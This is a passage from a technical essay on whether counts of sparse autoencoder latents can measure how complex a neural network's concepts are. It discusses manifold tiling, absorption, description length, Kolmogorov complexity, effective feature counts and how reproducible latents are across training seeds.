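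As with "blue square", the L1 penalty is lower when one latent points directly at a data point than when two latents add up to it. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly, but adding more reduces the total strength needed for the points in between. With evenly spaced latents and exact reconstruction, the largest total strength falls from 1.41 with four latents to 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so additional latents help less and less.

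Sparse autoencoders used at least 10,000 latents on higher-dimensional spheres, and the loss still did not level off. The measured β was about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions.

Tiling stopped when the data varied in radius as well as direction. Michaud and colleagues sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the center, and the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. In two dimensions that is about four latents instead of dozens. They consider varying radius more realistic, since features usually vary in strength. This result is probably the best reason to doubt that manifolds take up most of the latents in real dictionaries.

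A likely explanation is that a latent becomes active only when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26° of its direction. At radius 2 it is active within 63°, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. A latent that covers a narrow arc at one radius can therefore cover too wide an arc at a larger radius, or none at a smaller one.

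The evidence from real dictionaries is inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues estimated α from how often latents were active in two Gemma 2 dictionaries. The sorted frequencies fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. However, the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. Absorption and tiling may also make the latents' frequencies differ from the features' frequencies.

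They also looked for latents crowded together on a manifold, which should have nearly identical directions. In the Gemma dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined more closely, none of these neighbors was ever active. This is evidence against thousands of latents tiling a manifold, but the test would not detect a manifold covered by ten well-separated latents.

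### Ten latents for one number

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains so that it can predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width.

Ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million represent the number of characters in a line. One is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it has about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them.

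The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each length from 1 to 150 characters. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variance. Changing the activations within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this representation.

The character count is one quantity, but the dictionary represents it with ten latents, about two of which are active at a time, and its curve spans six dimensions. Its complexity could also be counted as one, because a linear probe predicts the number of characters very accurately (R² = 0.985) from a single direction, even though the model doesn't store the number along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of breaking a simple shape into many latents a "complexity tax".

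Similar latents appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, with some splitting by line width, so the number ten is not completely arbitrary. It is also close to the 12 given by the earlier rule of two latents per dimension. But that rule describes pairs of opposite directions, while these latents are tiles, each active on a limited range of lengths.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

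| | Latents for the whole manifold | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Few | The same few at every point |
| Shattering | Many | One or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | Many | Several, in groups that overlap between regions |

Capturing a manifold takes at most one latent for each dimension it spans. That limit would be two for a circle, but Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders used about four because a latent's strength can't be negative, so a direction and its opposite need separate latents. Even the ideal count therefore depends on whether such a pair counts as one or two.

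To see when each case occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents each, varying the limit on active latents from 3 to 25.

Capture was best when the sparsity limit was about four active latents. At lower limits, unrelated manifolds shared latents. At high limits, many redundant latents were active at every point, a problem called dilution. Even the best limit probably didn't allow complete capture, because most of the shapes span two to four dimensions, so capturing four shapes at once would usually take eight or more active latents. The number of latents for the same circle therefore depends on the sparsity limit.

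Bhalla and colleagues then studied nine concepts in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age, color and the day of the week. Moving the activations along some of these concepts' manifolds changed the model's answers smoothly, for example from words for cold weather to words for hot weather. They trained five types of autoencoder on one layer. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance the latents together explained.

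On average, adding latents to the group kept raising the explained variance well after the group had as many latents as the manifold had dimensions. None of the dictionaries captured manifolds compactly, a result Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

The researchers acknowledge that "manifold" is partly a hopeful name, since it is unclear whether real representations fit the mathematical definition. For example, some latents for years were active for years with the same last digit, while others were active for years in the same decade. These latents could be a fragmented representation of one curve, or the network might have separate features for the digits, in which case a count above one would be correct.

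### Would counting groups repair the measure?

If ten latents represent one quantity, an obvious repair is to find the group and count it once. Latents in a group don't necessarily point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues look at when they are active. They set sₐ to 1 when latent a is active and −1 when it isn't, then fit a model that gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

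exp(Σ Jₐᵦsₐsᵦ + Σ hₐsₐ)

Here hₐ accounts for how often latent a is active. The coupling Jₐᵦ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Captured manifolds should have positive couplings, shattered ones negative couplings and diluted ones a mixture. An algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, and a final step tests whether each group's activity varies along only a few dimensions.

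In a test with three latents each for colors, days and temperatures, couplings clearly separated the three families, while similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole dictionary for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, plus a group nobody had looked for that tracked measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Individual latents varied between autoencoders, but the shapes they jointly represented were very similar, which is a good reason to prefer groups to individual latents.

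But Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that belong to several manifolds blur the groups. The method could also group separate features that never occur together. If no object had two colors, for example, three unrelated color features would have strong negative couplings, much like three latents that each cover part of one color manifold. The check for low-dimensional activity helps only if separate features vary along more dimensions than a manifold would.

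Even if features were grouped perfectly, counting the groups would not measure complexity satisfactorily. Every manifold would have a count of one, whether it represented a single number or a complicated surface. "Blue" would have no count of its own, because it is a region of the color manifold.

We could instead count dimensions within each group. The character count would then score one if we count the coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve, or six if we count the dimensions the curve spans. The first number reflects the quantity itself, while the second reflects how much of its activation space the network uses. A simplicity argument based on the resources needed to represent a goal would presumably need a measure closer to the second.

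### Geometry varies between layers

A network can represent the same quantity with different shapes at different layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. At each layer, they measured how quickly reconstruction error fell as dictionary size increased, and estimated the dimension and curvature of the activations.

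Larger dictionaries helped less at layers with more strongly curved activations. Dimension and curvature together also predicted the rate for held-out blocks of layers better than layer depth did.

In the Gemma models, dimension and curvature are too closely correlated to separate their effects, so Zaher and colleagues trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. For manifolds of at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature only 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained with the largest dictionary. A sum of a few fixed directions lies in a flat space, so it can only approximate a curved shape.

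These results concern reconstruction error for whole layers, not counts for particular concepts. But if adding 50,000 latents reduces error more at one layer than at another, counts from the two layers aren't directly comparable, even when the dictionaries are the same size. A concept with five latents at layer 5 and twelve at layer 20 has not necessarily become more complex.

### Hard features can be faint

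In the allocation model, missing any feature adds the same error, but in practice missing a strongly represented feature adds more error than missing a weak one. Bhalla and colleagues had to rescale their artificial manifolds to the same average size, because otherwise the largest would have taken most of the dictionary's capacity. Nobody rescales the features in a real network, and their strength may depend on how hard they are to compute.

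In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to identify two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and output both in the same way, as a yes-or-no answer from the final layer.

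Yet a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that just before that layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. The network still used the hard property's weaker representation, since shifting the activations along that property's direction changed the network's answers about it but usually not its answers about the easy one.

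Part of the gap comes from learning order, since networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute hard features in more ways than easy ones. For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be built from "A or B" and "not both", or from "A without B" and "B without A". When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

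Features present in 10% of the data also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly. Some of this difference is expected, because a yes-or-no feature of fixed strength that is present in a fraction p of the data has a variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. But if rarity also makes the network's representation weaker, a rare concept is at a disadvantage in both the network and the autoencoder.

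Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may miss weak features, because features that explain little variance do little to reduce squared error. Suppose that the total variance is 1, that an easy and a hard property are each present on half the inputs, and that the penalty is 0.3 for each active latent. A latent for either property then adds an average penalty of 0.15. It would reduce the error by 0.50 for the easy property but only 0.05 for the hard one, so only the easy property's latent lowers the total loss. The autoencoder therefore has one latent for the easy property and none for the hard one, which makes the harder property look simpler.

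The error could also go the other way if the network spreads a hard feature over several intermediate patterns and the dictionary has a latent for each. Researchers can't correct a count by assuming that hard features are always fainter, because some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color more easily.

### What a comparison must hold fixed

Suppose a dictionary has 63 latents for one concept and 10 for another. If the first concept is ten times as common and β is 0.25, the allocation model predicts this difference even if the concepts have identical geometry. Researchers have to rule out frequency before attributing the difference to complexity.

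Researchers can test whether frequency affects the count by removing passages from the autoencoder's training text until the two concepts are equally common, then retraining the autoencoder and counting again. If the counts change with the frequencies, the original difference was at least partly due to how often each concept appeared in that text. Researchers usually can't retrain the network being studied, so they should also choose concepts that were about equally common in its training data.

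Concepts whose feature counts are compared should account for similar amounts of variance in the activations, and the counts should come from the same layer, with the same dictionary size, sparsity and counting procedure. Since no single sparsity level suits every concept, the ranking of concepts by count should also hold over a range of levels.

A study should let geometry vary between concepts, because differences in geometry might reflect differences in complexity. It should therefore check whether a concept's latents each cover part of one manifold or represent separate features. But a shape with more dimensions doesn't always take more latents. The autoencoder uses dozens of latents for a circle of fixed radius, even though one number specifies a point on it. When the radius varies, specifying a point takes two numbers, but the autoencoder uses only about four latents.

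## From counts to description length

Counting latents and counting coordinates can rank the same two shapes in opposite orders because the counts use different units. Information theory provides a common unit by measuring the complexity of something as the length, in bits, of its shortest description. But that length depends on the language of the description, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is only one of many languages that could describe the same activations.

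### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones, s, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K_U(s) = min{|p| : U(p) = s}

U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string.

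No procedure can calculate K for every string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by contradiction. If such a procedure existed, a program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits. In general, then, researchers can find short descriptions but can't be sure that no shorter one exists. Feature counts have a similar problem in practice. If a probe recognizes a concept from four latents, four are enough, but few researchers would test all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents to see whether two would also be enough.

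K also depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two universal languages, there is a constant C such that for every string s,

|K₁(s) − K₂(s)| < C

To see why, suppose we have an interpreter for the second language written in the first. The interpreter followed by a program in the second language is a program in the first. The complexity of a string in the first language therefore exceeds its complexity in the second by at most about the length of the interpreter. The same argument holds with the languages swapped.

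C is the same for every string, so it is negligible for very long strings but can decide the result for short ones. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that for any two strings of different complexity, one can design a universal language that reverses their order by building in the more complex string, so that a very short program prints it.

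Delahaye and Zenil hoped that languages would agree if nobody had designed them to favor particular strings. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines of one very small type, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. They counted how often each three-bit string appeared in the output, since strings with short programs should appear more often. For the Turing machines, 000 and 111 each made up about 44% of the output, and 001 and 110 about 0.3% each. Once they grouped strings that are mirror images or opposites, both systems ranked the groups identically. This agreement is weak evidence, because three-bit strings form only three such groups, and two random rankings of three things agree one time in six.

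### A dictionary as a language

A dictionary of latents, like a programming language, makes some things short to describe and others long, and translating from one dictionary to another takes extra bits. We can estimate how many for the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, which Leask and colleagues broke down into 2,304 meta-latents. Each latent used about four meta-latents. There are about 1.2 trillion ways to choose four from 2,304, so naming the four takes about 40 bits. Translating the whole dictionary therefore takes about two million bits, plus the bits needed to specify the strength of each meta-latent.

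In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a concept with three latents takes only about 12 more bits to describe than a concept with two. A guarantee that the choice of dictionary changes description lengths by at most two million bits is therefore too loose for comparing the two concepts.

The actual change for one concept is usually much smaller, because only the latents for that concept need translating, but it can vary between concepts. A concept with one latent in the large GPT-2 dictionary takes about 16 bits to name. In the small dictionary, it takes 40 bits if it has to be built from four meta-latents, but only 11 if it has a meta-latent of its own. Two concepts that look equally complex in one dictionary can therefore differ by 29 bits in the other, and a concept that looks simpler can become the more complex one, as "blue" did when its dictionary grew.

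### Counting with fixed features

Counting works much better when someone fixes the features in advance. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked why people find some concepts harder to learn than others. He showed participants drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei, with two possible values for each. A concept was a rule that divided the amoebas into members and nonmembers of a species.

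Feldman defined the Boolean complexity of a concept as the length of the shortest logical formula equivalent to it, where each mention of a feature adds one to the length. "Dark and large, or dark and small" is equivalent to "dark", so its complexity is 1. "Dark and large, or light and small" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

Every concept with three features and four members belongs to one of six types. Listing the members takes 12 feature mentions for each type, but the shortest formulas Feldman found have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. These lengths exactly predict the order of difficulty that psychologists had known since 1961: people find the first type easiest, the second harder, the next three about equally hard and the last hardest.

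Feldman then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features. Participants saw all the amoebas sorted into examples and non-examples for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each one from memory. Their accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. Complexity, together with whether the examples were the smaller or the larger group, explained about half of the variance in the results.

These lengths depend on the choice of features as much as feature counts do. Suppose we describe the amoebas by size and by a new feature, "matched", which is true of amoebas that are dark and large or light and small. The second type of concept now has a complexity of 1. "Dark" becomes "large and matched, or small and unmatched", which has a complexity of 4, so the two concepts have swapped complexities. Feldman's results are informative because he chose the features before measuring anything, and because people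 seem to see shading and size as separate properties. An autoencoder learns its features in training, and training with a different dictionary size can produce a feature like "matched".

Later work extended Feldman's approach to other kinds of concept. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) found that description length also accounted well for how people learn regular and irregular categories in two dimensions. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) tested how well language models could infer the meanings of invented words for numerical concepts from labeled examples. The models did better on concepts with shorter formulas in a simple language of logic and arithmetic. This is evidence that language models are biased toward simple concepts, but the researchers chose the language that defined "simple". A model could have this bias without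 storing the concepts as formulas in that language.

### The cost of naming latents

To convert a feature count into bits, we can ask how many bits it takes to say which latents a concept uses. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k latents from a dictionary of N, so naming one particular set takes

log₂ C(N, k)

bits. (Saying how many latents there are takes a few more.) If the concept is a weighted sum of latents, each also needs a coefficient. The last column assumes 7 bits for each coefficient, enough for 128 different values:

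| Latents used | Dictionary size | Bits to name them | Bits including coefficients |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 512 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 33 | 54 |
| 1 | 16,384 | 14 | 21 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 27 | 41 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 31 | 45 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 45 | 66 |

The first two rows match the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found. Describing base64 in the same network took 9 bits with the smaller dictionary and 33 with the larger one. A higher count doesn't always mean more bits. Naming three latents out of 512 takes about 24 bits, which is fewer than the 27 needed to name two out of 16,384.

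Within one dictionary, naming more latents takes more bits, at least up to half the dictionary. Ranking concepts by bits can therefore differ from ranking them by count only if some concepts need more precise coefficients than others. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, for example, a concept that needs two latents with 20-bit coefficients takes 67 bits, while one that needs three latents with 1-bit coefficients takes about 42. The second concept would rank as more complex by feature count.

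The formula gives every latent an equally long name, which is efficient only if concepts use all latents equally often. Bédard shows that when something has probability p, the best code gives it a name of about −log₂ p bits. His example is a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning range from 1 in 2 to 1 in 64. Names of equal length would take three bits per race, but shorter names for the favorites reduce the average to two.

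If we give shorter codes to latents that are active more often, a latent that accounts for one in a hundred activations takes about 7 bits to name, and one that accounts for one in a million takes about 20. Wabi-sabi would then be more complex than pleasure just because it comes up less often. That may be reasonable if rare concepts are also harder to turn into goals during training, but we can't use this measure as evidence that they are, because it already assumes so.

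The dictionary takes far more bits than the names. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, each with a direction in 768 dimensions, contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. But every concept described with the dictionary uses the same 134 million bits, so including them can't change how the concepts rank. Including only the directions each concept uses doesn't change the ranking either, because every direction takes the same number of bits and the total rises with the count.

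### Choosing a dictionary by description length

The dictionary's size does matter when the question is which dictionary to use. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder that gives the shortest description of the activations. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who must be able to reconstruct them to within a fixed error. The sender transmits the decoder once. For each activation vector, the sender then says which latents are active and how strongly. With enough data, the one-time cost of the decoder becomes negligible, and each vector takes at most about

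L0 × (B + log₂ N)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each latent's strength. In a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, this comes to 1,405 bits with B = 7. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376.

A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens is at the opposite extreme, much like the structureless dictionary that Gao and colleagues described. Its L0 is 1, the lowest possible, but naming the active latent takes about 1,999 bits, so the formula gives 2,006 in total. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The published autoencoder still has the shortest description, though the comparison favors it somewhat because its reconstructions explain only 93% of the variance.

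The method was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The autoencoders had different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels but the same reconstruction error, and their activation strengths were rounded to about 5 bits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had latents for small fragments of digits, while wide dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

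Minimizing description length gives researchers a reason to prefer one dictionary size to another, which a sparsity penalty alone does not. If the method also worked on language models, two researchers with the same network and data could agree on a dictionary before counting. They would still have to agree on how much reconstruction error to allow, since a different tolerance could select a different dictionary. The dictionary that best compresses all the activations also may not be the best for describing "honesty", which may contribute very little to the total description length.

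Ayonrinde and colleagues show that sparsity and description length can favor different dictionaries. Suppose that "blue" and "square" can each be present or absent, and that each occurs on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each. It can also have three latents that are never active together: blue without square, square without blue, and blue square. The table gives the average cost per input, using the best code for when each latent is active:

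| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both on 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Both on 5% of inputs (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Using three latents always gives a lower L0, but it shortens the description only when "blue" and "square" occur together often enough to justify a latent for the combination. Minimizing description length would therefore prevent only some of the composition that makes "blue" look complex.

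It has less effect on absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider animals and birds, where every bird is an animal. A general animal latent plus a bird latent gives the shorter description if the sender mentions whether something is a bird only after saying that it is an animal. The same calculation for Chanin and colleagues' data, with a parent on 25% of inputs and a child on a fifth of those, gives:

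| Dictionary and code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parent and child latents, each coded separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Absorption: the parent's latent is inactive when the child is present | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Parent and child latents, with the child coded only when the parent is present | 0.30 | 0.99 |

With an ordinary code, description length favors absorption, just as L0 does. The correct dictionary gives a shorter description only if the code already reflects the hierarchy, and then by less than 2%. A researcher would need to know which concepts belong to which families before the method could recover their latents.

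### Effective features

Another approach gives less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. The result, pᵢ, is latent i's share of the activity. The number of effective features is then

F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

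H is the entropy of the shares. If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one latent has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2.

To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues built 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 known features into five neurons, varying how often the features occurred. They then trained autoencoders with 40 latents on the networks' activations. The autoencoders' estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. An earlier measure based on the size of the weights worked well on the toy networks but failed on the autoencoders.

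Bereska and colleagues also tested whether F keeps rising as dictionaries grow, as the measured length of a coastline does when the ruler gets shorter. Their network had 64 hidden neurons, and its task was to determine whether one of three groups of four bits contained an odd number of ones. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents. F leveled off with an L1 penalty (λ) of 0.1 or more, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting.

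A plateau is useful because it makes the result less dependent on dictionary size. But it doesn't show that F has reached the right value, because a dictionary with absorption could also give a stable number. It also doesn't justify strong penalties in general. In Peng and colleagues' embedding models, too strict a limit on active latents seemed to cause the splitting.

In the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 of the 32,768 latents for one layer were active on a sample of text, but F was 5,600. The weighting reduced the count by almost three quarters. The size of the reduction is uncertain because Bereska and colleagues elsewhere give a peak of 10,000 for the same layer.

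The best evidence that F can be meaningful as an absolute number comes from networks that reverse or sort short sequences. F was about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, both in networks compiled from programs and in those trained from scratch. When the researchers compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than that, F fell with the number of dimensions, and performance declined and eventually collapsed. The networks apparently needed about as many dimensions as their original F.

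### A comparison with the local learning coefficient

Bereska and colleagues also compared F with a measure of complexity that doesn't use an autoencoder. The local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced for neural networks, measures how precisely a network's parameters must be set to keep its loss low. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains, it starts from V(c), the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

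V(c) ∝ c^κ

and the exponent κ is the local learning coefficient. Making c a hundred times smaller reduces the volume a hundredfold if κ is 1, and a millionfold if κ is 3. In the simplest case, where the loss is a smooth bowl and d parameters affect it, κ is d/2. Parameters that have no effect on the loss add nothing. A low κ therefore means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets as lower effective complexity. This is closer to Carlsmith's parameter simplicity than a count of latents is, because it reflects how many parameters a solution actually uses.

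The comparison used a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 53. Networks trained on such tasks often memorize their training examples first and suddenly learn to solve new ones much later, a pattern researchers call grokking. Across 100 saved versions of the network, F and the local learning coefficient had a correlation of 0.908. F dropped sharply when the network began to solve new examples, while the coefficient declined more smoothly.

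This is promising, but the 100 versions all came from one training run. Any two quantities that decline over the same run will be correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The result also compares stages of training, not concepts, so it doesn't show that a concept with a larger F needs more parameters.

### Do identical settings make comparisons valid?

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that F depends on how the autoencoder was trained. They argue that comparisons remain valid if every network is analyzed with the same settings, because changing the settings shifts all the measurements systematically.

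The same settings can affect two networks differently, however. Suppose two networks represent the same features in the same way, but the second network's activations are ten times larger. Its squared errors are then a hundred times larger but its L1 penalty is only ten times larger, so the penalty is ten times weaker relative to the errors. If both autoencoders use λ = 0.1, the second behaves as the first would with λ = 0.01. In the test with groups of bits, the count leveled off with λ = 0.1 but kept rising with λ = 0.01. The second network could therefore have a higher F in a large dictionary even though its features are the same.

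Rescaling the activations before training solves that problem, but a fair comparison needs more than identical settings. The networks' features can also differ in how often they occur together, and composition and absorption would then raise one network's count more than the other's. Bereska and colleagues also note that different starting values for the autoencoder can give different counts for the same network.

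F also describes a whole layer rather than a single concept, so a layer could have 5,600 effective features whether "honesty" used one of them or forty. One could instead apply the formula only to the latents attributed to a concept. Suppose the main latent for "starts with S" covers 80% of the S-words and 20 specific latents absorb 1% each. If all 21 latents are equally strong when active, F is about 3, which seems more reasonable than a count of 21. But the network might still have only one feature for the letter.

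The weighting also makes rare latents count for little, whereas a frequency-based code gives them long codewords. A latent that is active once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to F, but takes about 20 bits to name in such a code. F suits questions about how much of a layer's activity a concept accounts for, but a simplicity argument about goals depends on how many bits it takes to specify the concept.

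### Latents of unequal complexity

All these measures assign equal complexity to two latents with the same name length and activity. But one might detect the color of the sky, which a network can compute almost directly from the pixels, while the other detects whiskers, which take more computation.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured this difference for 10,000 latents in an image classifier called ResNet50. They obtained the latents from its last hidden layer, with a dictionary method related to sparse autoencoders. For each latent, they asked how early in the network a linear probe could predict its activity. If Iₗ is the amount of information that a probe can extract about the latent from layer l, then the complexity score over n layers is

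1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)/n

If I runs from 0 to 1 and there are ten layers, a latent scores 0 when a probe can predict it perfectly from every layer, and 0.9 when the probe can predict it only from the last layer.

The score measures how much computation it takes to make information usable, which ordinary information theory leaves out. An encrypted photograph contains exactly as much information about the sky as the original, but that information is much harder for a network to extract without the key.

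The simplest latents responded to things like sky, sea, straight lines and blurred backgrounds. Latents for ears and curves were among the more complex, and those for whiskers and insect legs were the most complex. More complex latents tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between complexity and learning time. By the end of training, they tended to have less influence on the network's decisions.

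A latent's complexity can also change. During training, the most influential features became available at earlier layers, possibly because the network had developed shorter ways to compute them. The complexity scores are approximate, because a linear probe may miss information that a layer holds in another form, and they come from a single network. Still, in this dictionary, a count of one could refer to a feature as simple as a patch of color or as complex as an insect's leg.

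Differences also appear between layers. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical record, where each token stands for something like a test result, a diagnosis or a drug. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, always with 3,072 latents, of which 16 were active at a time:

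| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of token types that activate a latent | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Latents that respond to only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Latents confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |

One latent at layer 6 was active on high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and on high white blood cell counts. A similar combination at layer 0 would probably take at least two latents. The same medical pattern could therefore have a lower count at layer 6, even though the model has to do more computation to represent it there.

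The number of token types isn't a pure measure of complexity, because a latent for "any laboratory test" would cover many token types but be very simple. Some of the layer 6 latents may also be mixtures of unrelated features. Only 21% of the latents reappeared with different random seeds, so the averages are more informative than any single latent.

An obvious correction is to give each latent its own complexity score and add up the scores for a concept. But this would count shared work twice. Bédard gives the rule for Kolmogorov complexity:

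K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x\*) + O(1)

Here x\* is the shortest program for x, K(y | x\*) is the length of the shortest program for y given x\*, and O(1) is an error no larger than a fixed constant. If the detectors for whiskers and insect legs share a detector for thin curves, computing the two together takes a shorter program than the two separate programs combined. The complexity of a concept therefore depends on what else the network already computes, which neither the number of latents nor their individual scores can show.

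## Comparing counts across training runs and models

When Sainsbury and colleagues retrained their medical autoencoders with a different random seed, only 21% of the latents reappeared. The seed sets an autoencoder's starting weights and does not affect the network under study, so any change in a concept's feature count between seeds is measurement error. A difference in counts between two networks is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than this error.

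### Same network, different seed

The standard test comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to match the two autoencoders' latents one-to-one, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both matchings.

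Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Training more autoencoders gave more latents a counterpart, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another run seemed to respond to fragments of words.

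Leask and colleagues had found close counterparts for 94% of latents, but their dictionaries were smaller and used an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was higher with L1 than with TopK, and that it fell as dictionaries grew or as k increased. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% across five seeds for a dictionary of just 15 latents. This pattern makes it harder to reach a stable count by repeating it in larger and larger dictionaries, because larger dictionaries vary more between runs.

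With only two runs, it is hard to tell a latent that usually appears from one that appeared by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. They also compared types of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs |
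|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable, meaning they appeared in at most 5% of the other runs.

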